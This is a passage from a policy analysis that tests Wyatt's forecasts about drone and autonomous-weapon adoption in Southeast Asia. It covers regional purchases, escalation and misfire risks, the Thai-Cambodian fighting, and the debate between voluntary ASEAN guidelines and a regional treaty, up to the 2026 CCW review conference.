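Indonesia and Malaysia have both turned to Turkey for large drones, which Wyatt only partly foresaw. He thought Indonesia might buy supervised systems from the United States or Russia, but he also noted a 2018 plan for its state aircraft maker to develop drones with Turkish Aerospace Industries. Indonesia ordered 12 of that company's Anka drones for its air force, army and navy, Tarigan reported in *Indonesia buys 12 Anka drones from Turkey's TAI business* (2023). The $300 million deal included training, support and technology transfer. The first Ankas arrived in September 2025, according to The Star's *'Strategic': Why are drones taking off among South China Sea claimant states?* (December 2025).

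Wyatt suggested that Indonesia might eventually build autonomous weapons under licence, perhaps with another middle power, much as it had learned to build Dutch-designed warships. The Turkish deal is a possible first step, but three years later Indonesia was still trying to speed up its own production. Antara News' *Defense Ministry maps out eight steps to expedite drone development* (2026) reports plans the ministry had prepared by August 2026. A month earlier, Indonesia had ratified defence cooperation agreements with Turkey and Malaysia, according to Antara News' *Indonesia moves to strengthen defense ties with Turkiye, Malaysia* (2026). The Malaysian agreement fits the regional cooperation Wyatt recommended, though it is far from a balancing alliance.

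Indonesia has chosen to buy both drones and crewed equipment, and has committed far more money to the crewed equipment. In July 2025 it signed multibillion-dollar deals for Turkish fighter jets and frigates, as Yaylali reported in *Turkey, Indonesia sign multibillion-dollar warplane, frigate deals* (2025). Wyatt, by contrast, had expected the price of crewed aircraft to push middle powers towards uncrewed ones.

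In 2021, Malaysia was flying leased American ScanEagle drones and the locally developed Aludra, according to Asian Military Review's *Indo Pacific UAV Directory 2021*. It has since ordered three Ankas to watch its waters from a base in northern Borneo. The air force completed the first test flight in April 2026, as Free Malaysia Today's *As drones saturate defence sector, experts tell what works for Malaysia* reported the following month.

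Vietnam has developed its own drones since the mid-2010s. The Star reports that the HS-6L drone can fly for up to 35 hours and that Vietnam is believed to have built it with Belarusian help. In 2024 the Vietnamese company Viettel unveiled the VU-MALE, a long-range drone with precision weapons. An unveiling is weaker evidence than a delivery, because the armed forces may never put the drone into service.

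The Philippines has relied partly on an ally. In late 2025, at Manila's request, the US Marine Corps temporarily stationed unarmed MQ-9A Reapers there for maritime surveillance. This gave the Philippines better information, but not the aircraft or the ability to operate them. The Philippines also has its own Israeli Hermes 450 and 900 drones, according to the news site Seasia. The site's estimate of 12 to 15 "strike-capable" drones is uncertain, because it describes the Hermes models as surveillance aircraft.

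The information on Thailand and Singapore is older, as Wyatt's inventory ends in 2019. It lists the Hermes 450 for Thailand, whose fighting with Cambodia in 2025 also involved drones. The inventory does not make clear whether Singaporean projects such as the Stinger entered service.

Most of the newer purchases are remotely operated surveillance aircraft with some automated flight functions. Vietnam's VU-MALE carries weapons, but nothing indicates that it chooses its own targets. Wyatt was right that Southeast Asian states would keep buying and building uncrewed systems and would find suppliers beyond the great powers. His central forecast, that they would be early adopters of autonomous weapons, has not yet been properly tested.

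### From buying drones to using them well

Drone sellers see a growing market in Southeast Asia. Sipalan (2026), in *At Malaysia's arms bazaar, drone dealers chase Southeast Asian market share*, found dozens of foreign firms competing for business in Kuala Lumpur, and a director at one Emirati company described demand as "very, very big". The director has a commercial interest in saying so, and even strong sales would not show that buyers can use what they buy.

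Collin Koh, a Singapore security analyst quoted by The Star, warned that complex uncrewed systems need specialist staff and data links that can resist jamming. Both could strain Southeast Asian budgets.

Software could ease the demand on staff by picking out suspicious vessels among thousands. Southeast Asian states were not yet routinely using AI analysis in maritime operations by January 2026, according to Eric Ang and Chong De Xian of RSIS, a Singapore think tank and graduate school. Governments were buying sensors faster than they were learning to use the data. Indonesia was linking its command centres, Malaysia was extending its radar coverage, the Philippines was due to receive coastal radars from Japan, and Vietnam was requiring vessels to carry tracking equipment.

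Ang and Chong divide maritime surveillance into four steps: collecting data, combining it from different sources, deciding quickly what to do, and keeping skills and systems up to date. Collection is usually the easiest to improve because a government can buy the equipment. The other steps depend on agencies sharing data and agreeing who will act, and in Southeast Asia overlapping responsibilities and concerns about sovereignty hinder both. Ang and Chong warn that the region could reduce its gaps in coverage while falling further behind in analysis.

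This supports Wyatt's view that organization matters as much as money, but it counts against his expectation of early adoption. Software that flags a suspicious ship for a human to check is much less demanding than a weapon that decides whether to fire on one. If navies and coastguards have not yet absorbed such software, they are unlikely to be ready for such weapons soon. However, the RSIS analysis is a short commentary on the region as a whole and does not assess Singapore separately. Singapore, which Wyatt rated highest, may have progressed further than its neighbours.

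## Regional stability and the proposal for ASEAN rules

Wyatt thinks autonomous systems could make Southeast Asia either safer or more dangerous, depending largely on whether governments agree on how to use them. A navy can use the same machine to cheaply watch for smugglers or test a neighbour's defences.

### How a conflict could start

Part of the danger is that neighbours cannot inspect each other's software. A government can count another country's warships and estimate their range, but it cannot tell from the outside whether a patrol boat's software only tracks ships or can also fire on them. The owner could prove what the boat does by revealing its code, but that would make the code easier to copy or hack. Wyatt expects this uncertainty to make neighbours suspicious and lead them to buy similar systems, which would push the original buyer to upgrade again.

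Autonomous systems also make provocation less risky. A government that sends an uncrewed aircraft over a disputed island risks no pilot and can more easily deny responsibility. There are no agreed rules for how the other side may respond. Wyatt gives the example of Singapore shooting down an Indonesian military drone in unclear circumstances. Even if neither side retaliated, the resentment would make the next incident harder to settle.

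The evidence on this point is mixed. Wyatt acknowledges that incidents between Turkey and Russia, and between Iran and the United States, did not provoke an armed response. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Cheap uncrewed machines may therefore lead to more incidents but make each one less likely to escalate. Wyatt uses the same reasoning when he describes uncrewed craft as a less risky way to assert a territorial claim than a warship.

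A separate problem is that a weapon may fire by mistake before anyone can stop it. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American frigate USS Jarrett was sailing near the battleship USS Missouri with the frigate's Phalanx, a human-supervised gun for shooting down missiles, active. The gun mistook chaff for a threat and fired on the Missouri. Chaff is metal strips that ships release to confuse enemy radar. Wyatt reports that no one was injured, mainly because the Missouri was well outside the gun's effective range.

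Wyatt uses the incident to show that a weapon can hit the wrong target without any technical fault. The gun reacted to its radar data but could not consider the wider situation as a person would, and the supervising crew did not prevent the error. Nobody took the shots for an attack because both ships belonged to the same navy, but a rival navy in disputed waters might have done so. If two autonomous patrols fired on each other, investigators might never learn why, and nearby crews could join the fight before their governments understood what had happened.

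Equipment can also fail. In 2007 a South African army anti-aircraft cannon malfunctioned and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. But navies have used guns like the Phalanx for decades without accidentally starting a war. The guns have a short range, and crews can leave them switched off until they expect an attack. Wyatt's warning applies more strongly to weapons that would patrol for days among fishing boats, coastguards and foreign warships.

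### Whether the region is in an arms race

Ian Storey, a Singapore-based scholar of Southeast Asian security, denies that the region is in an arms race. His disagreement with Wyatt is partly about what counts as one. Most definitions require each side to be buying weapons to outdo the other. The political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished such purchases from those that meet an "absolute need", which a state would have regardless of what its rival did.

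Much of the region's spending fits Storey's view, because countries would have had reason to do a good part of it whatever their neighbours bought: to replace old equipment, counter non-state threats and pursue industrial ambitions. Indonesia and Malaysia have also agreed to cooperate on defence while buying the same Turkish drones, which rivals in an arms race would be unlikely to do.

Wyatt predicts a destabilizing cycle of purchases, "if not a formal 'arms race'". He expects it to follow the adoption of autonomous weapons, which has barely begun, so Storey can be right about the present without disproving Wyatt's forecast. The evidence for Wyatt would be stronger if a state bought autonomous weapons soon after a neighbour did and gave that neighbour's purchase as its reason.

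### The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia

Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 and again in December. Mei Ching Liu of RSIS notes that armed drones inflicted damage, but both armies also used artillery and rockets, and Thailand carried out air strikes with crewed fighters. No public evidence shows that any of the drones selected its own targets.

Drones were more a tool of this conflict than a cause of it. Thailand and Cambodia had disputed parts of their border for decades. A Cambodian soldier died in a clash in May, and landmines injured Thai soldiers shortly before the July fighting. Thailand used crewed F-16s on the first day, so having expendable drones does not explain its willingness to escalate.

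The fighting is a weak test of Wyatt's warning because the weapons he worries about most were apparently absent. Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, considers a future clash with loitering munitions and ground robots. Leaders had time in July to meet and agree to a ceasefire, but Ngô fears that machines could move from detection to attack in seconds. He also expects more mistaken targeting in border areas, where soldiers, auxiliaries and civilians mix.

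That argument is plausible for a single exchange of fire, but less so for a whole war. Leaders can still negotiate after the first shots, however quickly the weapons fire. The greater danger is that a mistake in those first seconds kills enough people to make a ceasefire politically difficult.

### Shared surveillance

Wyatt first argues that uncrewed craft could help countries combat piracy and trafficking. Pirates and traffickers cross borders, and patrol boats cannot easily follow them because sending a warship into a neighbour's waters is politically sensitive, even to chase pirates. Uncrewed craft need less secrecy than crewed ones, so several countries could operate them openly and share what they record. For example, a Wave Glider might detect a suspicious ship and alert a regional information centre, which would ask the nearest country to respond.

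Wyatt looks to ReCAAP for the centre. ReCAAP is an Asian agreement under which governments share reports of piracy and armed robbery at sea. It already has procedures for handling them, but Indonesia and Malaysia have long stayed outside it. Both border the Strait of Malacca, so a surveillance system without them would have a serious gap.

The United States promoted its own version in November 2025, when Pete Hegseth proposed that it and ASEAN members develop shared maritime surveillance and tools for responding quickly to provocations. The proposal could give poorer members information they cannot collect themselves. But Hegseth presented it partly as an answer to Chinese conduct in the South China Sea, so joining could look like siding with the United States against China.

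This concern remained a year later, when Cepeda (2026) reported in *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* that Singapore would steer a US–ASEAN defence framework while the region weighed closer ties with Washington against Chinese sensitivities. A system limited to piracy and smuggling would be easier for every member to accept, but it would do less to deter China.

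In the 2021 article, Wyatt also warned that drones can blur the line between policing and war, since governments may use the same technology against criminals, insurgents and foreign forces.

### Wyatt's proposal for voluntary guidelines

Wyatt doubts that a ban on developing autonomous weapons would work, because dozens of governments and companies are already developing the underlying civilian technology. A ban would also give up the benefits he sees in surveillance and peacekeeping. He proposes that ASEAN members agree on a shared definition of autonomous weapons based on what the machines do, and on voluntary guidelines for using them and responding to someone else's.

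Wyatt thinks the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) is the best place to write these guidelines. It brings together the officials whose forces would use the weapons, and neither China nor the United States is a member. He suggests a dedicated group of experts within the ADMM.

Wyatt considers three wider forums and finds each less suitable. The East Asia Summit is mainly a meeting of national leaders and includes China, Russia and the United States. The ASEAN Regional Forum had 27 members when he wrote and a reputation as a "talk shop". The ADMM-Plus, which adds eight outside powers to the ADMM, has useful working groups and joint exercises, but its great-power members could delay or block an agreement.

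Wyatt models his proposal on two sets of ADMM guidelines, adopted in 2018 for encounters between military aircraft and in 2019 for encounters at sea. Both are voluntary and create no new legal duties. They borrow definitions and procedures from established sources, such as the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so members did not have to negotiate everything from scratch. The air guidelines are seven pages long and the maritime guidelines are six. Wyatt finds the lack of detail discouraging but argues that even an equally limited agreement on autonomous systems would help.

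Wyatt would add technology sharing to persuade governments that might see the rules as a threat to their sovereignty. He expects this to appeal to Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam more than to Singapore, which has more technology to give away. Sharing could build trust through joint training and staff exchanges. But sharing could also speed up the spread of the weapons that worry him, unless members limited it to surveillance and safety.

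The existing guidelines also cover only the high seas. Members accepted them partly because they did not apply to national territory, but rules with the same limit would not have covered the fighting on the Thai–Cambodian border. Such rules would also be hard to apply in waters that two countries claim. Because China does not belong to the ADMM, it would not help write guidelines for encounters in the South China Sea, where several members are most likely to meet its forces.

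Shared definitions would not solve the software problem either, because a government could truthfully describe a system as supervised and later change its code. Guidelines are more useful for managing an incident after it happens. For instance, they could require commanders to call each other before anyone retaliates for a lost drone.

### The case for a regional treaty

Ngô argues for binding limits in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*. The proposed treaty would ban weapons that select and strike people without further human oversight, and would give a person a veto over any lethal action. Members would notify one another of tests and set up a hotline for incidents. They would also suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years while they developed doctrine and law.

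Unlike Wyatt, Ngô expects ASEAN's armed forces to remain behind stronger powers in autonomous systems for years. He treats this as a reason to act soon, because states that import the weapons will also import software settings and training designed for other countries' wars, and may lose control over how quickly a confrontation develops. A treaty would let them decide in advance what to refuse from suppliers.

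Ngô's procedure has an advantage over the ADMM's because the treaty would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so a willing group could start without waiting for every ASEAN member. But if the states most likely to adopt autonomous weapons stayed out, the treaty would mainly restrain states that had no plans to use them.

The proposal is modeled on the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which took effect in 1997 and shows that Southeast Asian states can accept binding limits on weapons. But those states had no nuclear weapons to give up, and by mid-2025 none of the five recognized nuclear powers had signed the protocol that would commit them to respect the zone. A ban on certain software would also be harder to verify than a ban on warheads, because an inspector who saw a human veto working could not be sure that it would stay switched on in wartime.

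Unlike Wyatt's guidelines, a treaty would still give governments a legal reason to refuse a weapon and make a breach more damaging to their reputation. The ADMM could adopt the hotline and test notifications without a treaty, as voluntary measures, while members argued about the rest.

### What ASEAN has agreed so far

ASEAN's defence ministers discussed military AI in Penang on 26 February 2025. Their joint statement (ASEAN, 2025) lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. The ministers agreed that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines" and recognized the need for safeguards for human control over the use of force.

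The statement includes more of the incentives Wyatt proposed than of the rules. To narrow the AI gap between members, ministers promised training, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms. They did not define autonomous weapons, prohibit any use of them or set procedures for encounters between them. In July, the foreign ministers welcomed the statement and expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on regional stability, but Ngô still saw a need for practical limits.

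Muhammad Faizal of RSIS argues that ASEAN must be useful to its members to keep them united, which is one reason to start with cooperation. He suggests shared projects in disaster relief and the protection of undersea cables. Such projects are easier to agree on than limits on weapons. They could build some of the trust Wyatt considers necessary, but they would not give naval officers rules for responding to an unknown drone.

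The Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), an unofficial forum of military colleges and think tanks, met in Thailand in August 2025. Its *Chairman's Report* (2025) recommends that the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) write a code of responsible military AI. The speaker from one Indonesian institute wanted the code to be binding, and a Malaysian institute wanted binding regional policies in the long term. Singapore's speaker preferred to work through existing bodies and begin with non-combat uses. Cambodia, which had fought Thailand a month earlier, was not listed among the countries represented.

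At the ministers' meetings in Kuala Lumpur later that year, Malaysia's defence minister announced another joint statement on AI and called it a commitment to a responsible approach, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) reported that the Philippines then made AI a key area of its 2026 chairmanship. Singapore, which took over the ADMM chair for 2027 in October 2026, also held it in 2018, when ministers adopted the air guidelines that Wyatt uses as a model.

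### Southeast Asia in the UN talks

The main global talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. When Wyatt wrote, neither Indonesia nor Singapore belonged to it. Singapore joined in 2023, but by late 2025 the only other full parties in Southeast Asia were Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. Vietnam had signed without ratifying, and Thailand was an observer.

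The most active ASEAN members take different positions on autonomous weapons. The Philippines supports a binding agreement, although it did not join a September 2025 statement, delivered by Brazil, that called for negotiations. Thailand, which had fought with Cambodia in July, did join. Singapore joined Australia, Britain and Canada in a more cautious statement that discussed next steps but did not call for negotiations. These differences would make a binding ASEAN rule difficult, though they leave room for voluntary guidelines.

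New rules could also affect weapons that ASEAN members already have or may buy. The UN group's working definition from May 2025 covers weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Liu warns that this could include the missile-defence guns on Vietnamese frigates and the loitering munitions that have interested Indonesia and Malaysia. Rules based on a broad definition could cover weapons that navies already consider routine, but a narrow definition could leave out most of what the region is likely to buy.

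At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the parties agreed to develop new rules within two years and left open whether those rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*). The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement after more than a decade of talks.

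Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives a more critical account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A majority had backed completing negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text commits states only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so Russia and the United States can still block binding rules later.

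This outcome strengthens Wyatt's argument for regional action, but not his preference for a consensus body. Negotiating in the ADMM would exclude Russia and the United States, but any ASEAN member could still block an agreement. Some observers of the UN talks want states to consider a separate process that does not require unanimity. Such a process could also give a full vote to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which do not have one under the CCW.
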